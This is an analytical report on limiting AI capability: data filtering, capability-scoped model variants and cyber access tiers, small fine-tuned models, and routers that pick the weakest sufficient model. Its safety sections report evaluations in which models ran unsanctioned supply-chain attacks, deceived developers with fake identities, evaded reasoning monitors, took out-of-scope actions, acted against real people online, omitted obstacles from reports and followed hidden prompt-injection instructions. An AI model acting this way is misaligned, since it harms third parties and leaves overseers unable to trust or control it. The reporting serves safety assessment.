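A developer could also let the model learn the skill but control where it is stored. In gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer directs what the model learns from chosen material into one part of the network, then deletes that part after training. This might need less careful labelling than filtering, because once the part has begun to specialise, the model may store related unlabelled material there too. Rathi and Radford consider the approach promising but did not test it against their own method.

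Michaud and colleagues separated two parity skills, which gives some reason for optimism, but those skills had nothing in common. If programming and hacking share most of their mechanisms, a developer would have to either delete the shared mechanisms and damage the model's programming ability, or keep them and leave much of its hacking ability intact.

Developers can also use unlearning to suppress the skill in an existing model, then train a new model to imitate the modified one. The original may still contain the suppressed knowledge, but the new model is trained only on its behaviour after unlearning. According to Rathi and Radford, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that such a model could match one trained only on harmless data. However, the developer has to pay to train a second model, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

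### Thousands of tasks, a handful of models

Filtering makes a model less capable in one chosen field, but the rule about least capable models requires much more. The mail firm doesn't need chemistry, contract law or poetry either. To meet the rule by filtering, a developer would have to train a new model for each combination of fields that some customer needs. Even with only ten fields to include or leave out, there would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, and ten fields would be a very coarse division of the thousands of tasks in O*NET.

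A developer could train one model with ten removable parts, each covering a different field, and delete parts to produce any of 1,024 versions. This would be cheaper than training each version separately. But the developer would have to choose the fields before training and could remove only those. Someone would also have to check that each version still did its job, because deleting one part might damage the others.

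Neither method removes general ability. A model trained without medical text still reads, plans and writes just as well, and the mail assistant might use those skills to write a convincing fraudulent letter. Filtering therefore suits a few very dangerous fields that almost no customer needs, such as the design of biological weapons. It can limit the knowledge of those fields in every customer's model, but it can't fit a model to one customer's task.

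Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer wouldn't need to train the two separately, because most of the effect of filtering comes early in training. It could filter the data at first and add the sensitive material later for the trusted version. The two versions would differ in what they can do, though this is still far from having one model per task.

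### Anthropic's restricted models

A capability-scoped variant is a version of a model in which the developer has reduced or blocked capability in one field, or reserved it for approved users. Companies mostly sell versions that differ in other ways. Almost all the prominent examples of capability-scoped variants concern cybersecurity.

Claude Opus 4.7 is the closest example of an actual reduction in capability. Anthropic said in its announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests, and invited security professionals to apply for access through a verification programme.

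That wording describes only an attempt. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 is less capable at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, but a weaker model would be less capable even if the attempt had failed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports large gains in several other areas over the previous Opus model. If cyber skill grew more slowly than coding skill, that would be some evidence of a targeted effect. The best evidence would be a comparison with the same model trained without the attempt, which would show how much cyber skill the model lost and what else it lost.

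Anthropic left the skill in its next generation of models. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 is available to vetted partners. Fable 5, the public version, uses classifiers (programs that sort requests into allowed and suspect) to detect dangerous uses. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 passes it to a fallback, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8, rather than simply refusing it.

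A user whose request is flagged gets a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was far worse than Mythos 5 at producing working exploits. The fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive, because a programmer with an innocent question still gets an answer. Anthropic can therefore reasonably flag more requests than it could if every flag meant a refusal.

When the classifiers miss a request, the user gets the full model. Suppose, as an invented example, that they miss 5% of harmful requests, independently of one another. Someone who needs only one answer and tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one request through. Someone whose attack needs three requests in a row to succeed has a chance of about 1 in 8,000 on each run. So the classifiers protect much better against long projects than against single questions. In reality the misses would not be independent, since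 a person who finds a wording that works can use it again. However, the company can also close the account of someone who keeps triggering the classifiers.

Fable 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 as a product, because an ordinary customer can do less with it, but the underlying model is the same. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have everything that the vetted partners have. The firm that uses Fable 5 to sort its mail benefits from having some of the model's capability blocked, but it hasn't chosen a smaller or weaker model.

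### OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI has gone further in varying access by customer. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it planned to make available to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access to the most sensitive capabilities.

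OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access for the next release. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised attacks on their own systems. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The standard version declines and offers defensive help, while the version for verified defenders writes the demonstration. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees to run it against a live target.

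OpenAI stated that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability beyond GPT-5.5". The company had trained it mainly to be more permissive, and expected it to do no better than the standard model on some tests. The three levels therefore differed mainly in how readily they refused requests, and a customer on the lowest level had a model about as good at hacking as the one OpenAI reserved for specialists.

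This was true for only a few weeks. In June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive and more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gap is small, and if GPT-5.5 refused some of the test's tasks, part of it may reflect fewer refusals rather than greater skill.

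In August, OpenAI organised Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for their work. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is GPT-5.6 Sol with further training to improve its capabilities. It beat OpenAI's other models, including Sol with Blue access, on every cyber test in the company's comparison, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Refusals may again explain some of the difference, because Sol can still refuse some requests from Blue users, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes.

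OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) calls it a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, the company's general flagship. OpenAI rates its cyber capabilities as Critical, one level above the High rating it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, and at first offered it only to selected Daybreak Red customers. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) attributes the limited release to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

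*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports two of OpenAI's own comparisons between GPT-6 Cyber, the reserved model, and Astra, the general one. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra with Blue access completed none, but it refused every task, so its score doesn't show whether it could have done them. On a test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra 32%. If Astra made a full attempt at that test, it already had the skill, and the special training raised the score by about a quarter.

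Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release in August because the model reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing. This also suggests that the general model has most of the skill. The company's approach to Astra is therefore closer to least privilege than to least capability. Each customer gets permission to use as much of the skill as their work justifies, and the rest stays in the model behind safeguards. This helps against misuse by customers but does less to prevent errors by the model itself, which may hack into something by mistake when no one has made a request that the safeguards would catch.

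To reduce that second risk, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to respect limits. In tests without OpenAI's usual deployment instructions, the model avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These are the company's own tests, and a model may behave differently on a real network. But if the figures hold up, a security team worried about an AI system attacking the wrong target would have good reason to prefer the more capable model.

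## Can a small specialised model do the job, and is it safer?

The mail firm could rely less on a developer's safeguards by choosing a system that never had much capability to restrict. People call several kinds of system "narrow", and they differ in what a user or an intruder could do with them.

A purpose-built model learns one task from the start. A classifier for the firm's mail takes in a message and returns one of, say, ten folder labels. It can misfile a message, but nobody can make it write malicious code, because it can't produce text.

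A small general model can do the job. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, defines a small language model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds quickly enough for one user. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. These models can still write programs, letters and recipes, but less well than large ones.

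A fine-tuned model is a general model, small or large, trained further on a single task. In normal use it looks like the classifier because it answers every message with a folder name.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Suppose the firm fine-tunes a general model on 10,000 sorted messages, rewarding the right folder name for each. None of the examples depends on whether the model can write code, so the training does not penalise the model for keeping that skill. It mainly changes what the model does by default when given a message.

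Fine-tuning may also change very little of the model. In LoRA, a common method that Belcak and colleagues recommend for its low cost, the original weights stay fixed and the developer trains only a small correction to them. For a layer with weights $W$, the new weights are

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the correction contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. When the firm stores the correction in a separate file, anyone with access to the files can leave it out and run the original general model.

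Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the new examples don't use, especially if it changes all the weights. But the firm can't choose which skills get worse, and a little more training may restore them, as it often does after unlearning.

The firm can get some of the classifier's safety by adding ordinary software that accepts only the ten folder names from the model and discards anything else. A malicious message could then cause a misfiling but not a fraudulent letter. The software limits the model's permissions without reducing its capability, so an intruder who bypassed the software would have a general-purpose model to use.

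### Small models inside agents

Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are powerful enough for most of the steps an AI agent performs, and are cheaper and easier to adapt. An agent may call a language model dozens of times in one job, to pick a tool, fill in a form or summarise a page. Its developers already use long prompts to confine the model to a small part of its abilities, so a small model fine-tuned for those prompts should suffice. It may do better, because the agent's software needs every answer in one exact format, and a model trained only on that format is less likely to produce another.

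Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. They also describe how to convert an existing agent to use small models. The developer records the agent's calls to its large model, removes personal data, groups similar calls into tasks, picks a small model for each task and fine-tunes it on the recorded examples (they suggest 10,000 to 100,000). The developer then repeats the process as usage changes.

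One objection is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because it understands language better. Belcak and colleagues reply that the studies behind this claim hold model design constant and don't account for fine-tuning. A small model can also narrow the gap by doing more computation per answer. They add that any advantage large models have in abstract understanding should matter little once an agent has broken a problem into simple steps.

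That last reply assumes that the problem has been broken down correctly. In one of the designs Belcak and colleagues propose, a large model breaks it down and hands the simple steps to small models. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that also favours small models as the default, reserves large ones for complex reasoning, long documents and judgements where safety is at stake. Such an agent makes far fewer calls to a large model, which saves money and energy. But it still includes the large model, so an intruder who takes over the agent may be able to use all of that model's capabilities.

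Small differences in reliability also compound over an agent's many steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67% of 20-step jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 90%.

Belcak and colleagues are less sure about cost, which they call an open question. They accept that a provider serving many customers with one large model can keep its machines busier than a firm running its own small one, and that the firm must also pay staff to maintain it. Their case is almost entirely about cost and convenience, so it does not settle whether small models are safer.

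### Small models against larger ones

To show that small models are strong enough, Belcak and colleagues collect results that mostly come from the models' own developers:

| Small model | Parameters | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 2.7 billion | 30-billion-parameter models | About equal at commonsense reasoning and writing code |
| Nemotron-H (NVIDIA) | 2 to 9 billion | 30-billion-parameter models of the same generation | About equal at following instructions and writing code |
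| xLAM-2-8B (Salesforce) | 8 billion | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | Better at calling software tools |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Better, in a comparison of reasoning models |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the mail firm, because they compare small models trained for one kind of work with the large commercial models of their time. DeepSeek trained its model on answers written by a much larger one, DeepSeek-R1. These results make it plausible that a fine-tuned small model could sort mail as well as a frontier model. They are weaker evidence that it could match the frontier models of late 2026, which are much more capable than GPT-4o.

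Benchmark averages also reveal little about how a model handles unusual inputs. If 1% of the firm's messages are hard, such as legal threats buried in friendly letters, 10,000 recorded examples will include only about 100 hard ones. If the answers in those examples come from the old large model, the small one will also learn its mistakes. Belova and colleagues, who want to replace general models with small specialists, concede that training a model of 3 to 32 billion parameters on good material from one field often produces fluency and recall without deep reasoning. They propose generating training problems from explicit structures, such as a network of medical facts, so that the model practises combining facts.

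General models have been catching up with specialised ones in protein design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models, using only reasoning and code, matched or beat specialised biology models on most of the tasks in its computer tests, but were clearly worse at predicting a protein's complete structure. A laboratory that needs complete structures therefore has good reason to use a specialised model, which is both narrower and better at that task. But each specialised model accepts only certain kinds of input. When OpenAI's researchers already knew which two atoms formed a bond, they could tell the general model, whereas a specialised model would have needed new software or further training to use that fact.

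### The smallest sufficient model keeps shrinking

Even a firm that has found the smallest model that works can't expect it to remain the smallest for long. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures how quickly this changes. It defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where the effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. If $N_0$ is the smallest size that reaches a fixed score today, the smallest size after $t$ months is

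$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{-t/3.3}$$

After a year, $N_0$ has shrunk by a factor of about 12. If the firm approved an 8-billion-parameter model as the smallest sufficient model, then on this trend, one with about 640 million parameters could reach the same score a year later.

The exact rate is uncertain, and the researchers note that it depends on the benchmarks and the reference model. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) repeats the figure of 3.3 months from the original fit to 29 open models. Belcak and colleagues cite the SmolLM2 family, whose largest model has 1.7 billion parameters and matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years before, a reduction in size by a factor of about 6 per year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measured training compute instead of size and found that the amount needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months,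 or falls by a factor of about 3 per year.

The trend doesn't extend to factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts could be recalled by 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. If the number of facts stored per parameter had grown as fast as reasoning scores, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 points a year. They gained about 1.6, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models seem to have become better at using language and procedures without storing many more facts per parameter.

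After a year, the sufficiency and minimality claims behind an approval therefore need separate checks. The sufficiency claim still holds if the mail hasn't changed, because the approved model sorts it as well as before. The minimality claim probably no longer holds, unless the job depends on storing many facts. A newer, smaller model with the same reasoning score would probably store fewer facts, so a firm worried about dangerous knowledge could reasonably count it as less capable. For a firm worried about planning ability, the smaller model might save money without making the system any safer.

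A limit on size would also weaken with time. With a doubling time of 3.3 months, the best model under a 10-billion-parameter limit will, after a year, perform like a 124-billion-parameter model from when the policy began. Staying behind the frontier also limits capability only temporarily. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

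### Are weaker models safer?

A weaker model can't do some of the harmful things a stronger one can. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attack. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test therefore doesn't show that Astra could break into a well-defended real company. But if Sol can't complete this attack, it can't do so for a criminal or by mistake.

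It is harder to determine whether a weaker model is less likely to misbehave. AISI studied this in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others will install. Before Astra's release, AISI asked it to complete a security exercise in which other language models simulated the whole environment, and recorded whether it attacked software outside the exercise. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests.

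Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity were off. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed their behaviour.

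The percentages also reflect both skill and willingness, because a run counts only if the model finishes the attack. Sol may have attempted the attack in more than 6.3% of runs but sometimes failed. However, AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, so skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

OpenAI's own test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. It gave them difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the permitted target. OpenAI reports that without the safeguards it uses in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The security firm Socket objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, though OpenAI does mention them in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days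 after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A buyer who saw only one of these tests would misjudge how general its result was.

Other results show no steady rise in cheating with capability. AISI counts a model as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach its goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Decoder reports cheating rates in AISI's cyber tests of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the differences between the OpenAI models could be due to chance. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five, although it is stronger at cybersecurity than Opus 4.7.

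Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, did much worse in a real incident. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These are totals, not rates, and they all come from one challenge.

For the mail firm, the greater danger may be a model that is easy to fool. Anyone can attempt prompt injection by sending the firm a message with instructions for the model, such as "forward the last ten invoices to this address". OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol and takes fewer destructive actions. Stronger models may be better at distinguishing the firm's requests from text that only looks like them. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission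 before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes took that as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Stronger models may also be harder to supervise. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers told it to try, although the company says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In the next release, both GPT-6.2 models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

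These are all frontier models, so the results are poor evidence about how an 8-billion-parameter model would behave, but they do count against the assumption that a less capable model is always safer. A firm can roughly compare two models by multiplying the chance $q$ that each misbehaves on a request by the damage $D$ it would then do. Suppose, using invented figures, that malicious messages fool a weak model 5% of the time and a strong one 0.5% of the time, and that the weak model then does \$100 of damage and the strong one \$5,000. The expected loss per malicious message is \$5 for the weak model and \$25 for the strong one. If the firm restricts permissions so that neither model can do more than \$100 of damage, the strong model's expected loss falls to 50 cents, and it becomes the safer choice. A firm therefore can't rank models by safety without knowing what each will have access to.

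### Narrow models in dangerous fields

A narrow model can be dangerous if it specialises in a dangerous field. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on genomes, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced viruses that killed *E. coli*. These viruses don't infect people, but the article warns that a fairly lightweight model with good biological data could also design toxins.

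Such models would look harmless on a general index. Most can't write a letter or a computer program, and they are much smaller than frontier language models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers typically release them with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested whether leaving viral proteins out of the training data could make ESM-2 protein models safer. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made them worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, and largely preserved their ability with other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing viral families restored the lost performance. This requires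 access to the viral data and, even for the largest model, only about $80 of computing time.

Even if a developer keeps such a tool private, others may soon be able to rebuild it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general coding agents can recreate biological models from limited published information. If they can, withholding the original will protect less as the agents improve. For a firm choosing between models, a specialised model is safer only if the task it specialises in is not itself hazardous.

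### Adding safety to the standard

The standard for sorting mail has so far been a minimum accuracy. If safety is part of the job, the firm also needs a maximum rate for each kind of failure that could do serious harm. Let $H_j(m)$ be how often system $m$ fails in way $j$, and let $h_j$ be the highest rate the firm will accept. The system is sufficient if

$$P(m) \ge s \quad \text{and} \quad H_j(m) \le h_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

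For the mail assistant, the failures might include obeying an instruction hidden in a message, acting outside its permissions, and giving a confident answer when it should have passed the message to a clerk. Like accuracy, the rates of these failures must be measured by testing the system as the firm will run it.

Suppose three candidate models sort 98.2%, 98.9% and 99.5% of messages correctly, so all meet a 98% standard. The weakest obeys 6% of hidden instructions, the middle one 0.8% and the strongest 0.2%. The weakest never acts outside its permissions, but the middle one does so on 0.1% of test jobs and the strongest on 2%. If the firm accepts a rate of at most 1% for each type of failure, only the middle model is sufficient. If it had considered only accuracy, it would have chosen the weakest model, which is the easiest for an outsider to fool.

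Checking that a system meets these limits takes a lot of testing. If a system shows no failures in 300 independent tests, the firm can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the firm needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and attackers may still find methods that the tests didn't include. If no candidate passes, the firm can reduce the system's access, keep a clerk in charge of the risky steps, or go back to the purpose-built classifier, which can't forward invoices in response to a hidden instruction.

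## Can a router choose the weakest sufficient model for each request?

A firm that uses one model for all its mail needs one that can handle the hard messages, so it uses that model to file newsletters too. A router instead chooses among several models for each request, so in principle it could pick the least capable sufficient model for every message.

### Predictive routers and cascades

A predictive router chooses a model before any model has answered. To build one, the firm runs every candidate model on a set of old messages and records which answers were right. Software turns each message into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that messages with similar content get similar numbers. When a new message arrives, the router estimates each model's chance of success from its results on similar old messages. It may look up the old messages with the closest embeddings or use a small neural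 network trained on the records.

A cascade tries the cheap model first, and a scoring program estimates how likely the answer is to be right. If the score is below a threshold, the cascade discards the answer and passes the request to a stronger model. FrugalGPT (2023) is an early cascade, and RouteLLM (2024) is an early predictive router trained on comparisons between models' answers.

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per message and the large one costs 20, and the cascade accepts 70% of the small model's answers. Every message goes through the small model and 30% also go to the large one, so the average cost is

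$$1 + 0.3 \times 20 = 7$$

This is about a third of the cost of using the large model for everything. If accepted answers are right 97% of the time and escalated ones 90% of the time, the overall accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.97 + 0.3 \times 0.90 = 0.949$$

The large model has the lower success rate because it gets the harder messages. A firm that requires 98% accuracy can't use this cascade, even with a better large model, because the scoring program accepts wrong answers to 2.1% of all messages. A perfect large model would raise overall accuracy only to 97.9%. The firm would have to raise the threshold, which would send more messages to the large model and increase the cost.

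A predictive router that sent the same 30% of messages to the large model would cost slightly less, 6.7 units, because it wouldn't run the small model on them first. But it has to route each message without an answer to check, so it would probably choose the 30% less well.

### What a router optimises

Markovic-Voronov, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models*, give the usual objective. For a request $q$, the router picks the model $j$ that maximises

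$$\hat{P}_j(q) - \lambda\, c_j(q)$$

where $\hat{P}_j(q)$ is the predicted quality of the model's answer, $c_j(q)$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much quality the firm will give up to save a unit of cost.

In *LLMRank*, Agrawal and Gupta (2025) tested the effect of changing $\lambda$ using RouterBench, which records the answers of 11 language models to 36,497 prompts and the cost of each answer. On their test prompts, GPT-4 alone scored 81.2% and cost \$17.24. Their router scored 84.3% for \$5.78 when $\lambda$ was zero, and 79.4% for \$1.41 when $\lambda$ was higher.

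Like Belova and colleagues' formula, the objective has no minimum standard, so the router may pick a cheap model that falls short of what the firm requires. To follow the rule more closely, the router would have to pick the cheapest model whose predicted chance of success meets the standard. Those predictions can be too high, so a cautious firm would use the low end of the likely range. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used the low end within the usual objective, which improved accuracy by 1 to 14%, depending on how they made the predictions.

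The objective also uses cost in place of capability, but the cheaper model can be the more capable one. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 leading models on ten tests. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about ten times as much to run as Qwen3-235B, an open model, but averaged 47.3% against Qwen's 55.7%. If both models sufficed for a task, a router that minimised cost would choose Qwen, the more capable model by this measure. A firm could replace cost in the formula with a capability score, but it would first need to decide how to rank the models.

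### How often a small model is enough

For each RouterBench prompt, Agrawal and Gupta identified after the fact the cheapest model that gave the best answer. This model had fewer than 20 billion parameters for 52.8% of the prompts and was GPT-4 for only 2.0%. The models tested date from 2023 and earlier, and small models have improved since.

The figure probably overstates how often a small model suffices. Agrawal and Gupta dropped the prompts that no model solved, so the figure excludes the hardest requests. About three quarters of the remaining prompts come from multiple-choice tests, where a weak model can guess correctly. Random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and because the model is chosen after the answers are known, each lucky guess by the cheap model counts as a success.

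Mistral-7B was the best choice more often than any other model, for 28.9% of the prompts. But Agrawal and Gupta report that it scored 26.6% and 26.1% on the two largest tests, about what guessing would achieve. These scores are hard to reconcile with the model's reported overall score of 57.1%, so it is uncertain how many of its right answers were lucky guesses. Even without guessing, one right answer doesn't show that a model is sufficient for that kind of request. The firm would need to see it succeed repeatedly on similar requests.

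### Routers compared with the ideal choice

Li and colleagues compared ten routing methods on more recent models. They tested some on a pool of 20 small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and others on the 13 leading models. The table gives average accuracy:

| Way of choosing | 20 small models, 15 tests | 13 leading models, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random model for each question | 48.8% | 53.5% |
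| Best single model for everything | 68.0% (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0% (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best single model for each test | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Ideal choice for each question, after the fact | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best routers did slightly better than the best single model but were 17 to 20 percentage points below the ideal choice. They did about as well as picking one model for each test. Li and colleagues suggest that the routers gain mostly by recognising broad subjects, such as maths or code. Such a router may learn which model is best at maths without learning which maths questions are easy enough for a weaker one.

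Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to questions that only a few models get right. In the small-model comparison, about 12% of the questions had at most three correct models out of 20, and two of the leading routers got only about 24% of these right. But no router could close the whole gap, because some of the ideal choice's score comes from lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the ideal choice scored 97.0% and the best small model scored 59.3%.

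The best router in the comparison of leading models, Avengers-Pro, could match GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. It is also one of the simplest, sorting requests into 64 groups by similarity and recording how well each model does in each group. Several more complicated routers never matched GPT-5. When Li and colleagues reran FrugalGPT with Qwen3-235B as the cheap model and GPT-5 as the strong one, it averaged 59.7%, so its success with older models is a poor predictor of how well it works with current ones.

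The commercial router they tested, from a company called OpenRouter that sells access to many developers' models, did worse. It averaged 49.7% on the nine tests it could take, while GPT-5 alone averaged 65.6%. It cost about 23% less than GPT-5. It chose from a different pool of models, but that pool included GPT-5, so it could have matched GPT-5's score by always choosing it. The result applies to the service as of around December 2025.

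Other companies also use routing in their products. Li and colleagues mention OpenAI's GPT-5, which has real-time routing, and Hugging Face's HuggingChat Omni, but they did not test either router. According to Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, Apple runs a smaller model on the device and a larger one in the cloud.

### Why routers overuse strong models

A router can also get the right answer from a stronger model than it needed. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, define this error precisely. Let $u_i(x)$ be the score of model $i$'s answer to request $x$. Among the models that fit the budget, the acceptable ones are

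$$\mathcal{A}(x) = \{\, i : u_i(x) \ge \max_j u_j(x) - \delta \,\}$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance, set to zero when answers are simply right or wrong. The router overpays if it picks an acceptable model when a cheaper one was also acceptable. This is close to the rule about least capable models, with price in place of capability. However, the standard is relative. If every model gets a request wrong, all of them count as acceptable, and the best choice is the cheapest wrong answer.

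On RouterBench, 94.7% of requests had acceptable models at different prices, so routers had many chances to overpay. As the budget rose, several routers sent almost every request to GPT-4, although it was the ideal choice for fewer than 20%. Jev 1.14, a commercial decision model not trained for this routing task, overpaid on 79% of RouterBench requests when it had no budget limit and was instructed to ignore cost.

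Lai and colleagues trace the problem to how routers score models. A router's score for a model combines the model's average score over all requests with an adjustment for the current request. Strong models have higher averages, so the router usually chooses them even when a cheap model would do equally well. The higher averages have no effect when the budget is too small for the strong model.

To check this explanation, they separated the two parts of the score. When a cheap and an expensive model were equally good, one common type of router preferred the expensive one 97.6% of the time. It did so 98.6% of the time using only the averages, but 46.0% of the time, close to chance, using only the adjustments. The routers also overused expensive models on the requests they had trained on, so a failure to generalise to new requests can't fully explain the problem.

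Their own router, EquiRouter, learns to prefer the better model, or the cheaper one when quality is equal. On RouterBench it matched GPT-4's accuracy at 89% of GPT-4's cost. Across four benchmarks, it needed between 78% and 95% of the cost of always using the strongest model, so the savings were modest. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers had no reliable prices and used model size instead, which is arguably closer to what the rule is about.

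Results for the same method can vary a lot between studies. Agrawal and Gupta reported that their router beat GPT-4 at a third of the cost. Lai and colleagues trained their version of it on 40% of RouterBench, and it never matched GPT-4. When they trained it on 80%, it matched GPT-4 at 88% of the cost. They probably also tested it on the unsolved prompts that Agrawal and Gupta had removed, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

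### The cost of training a router

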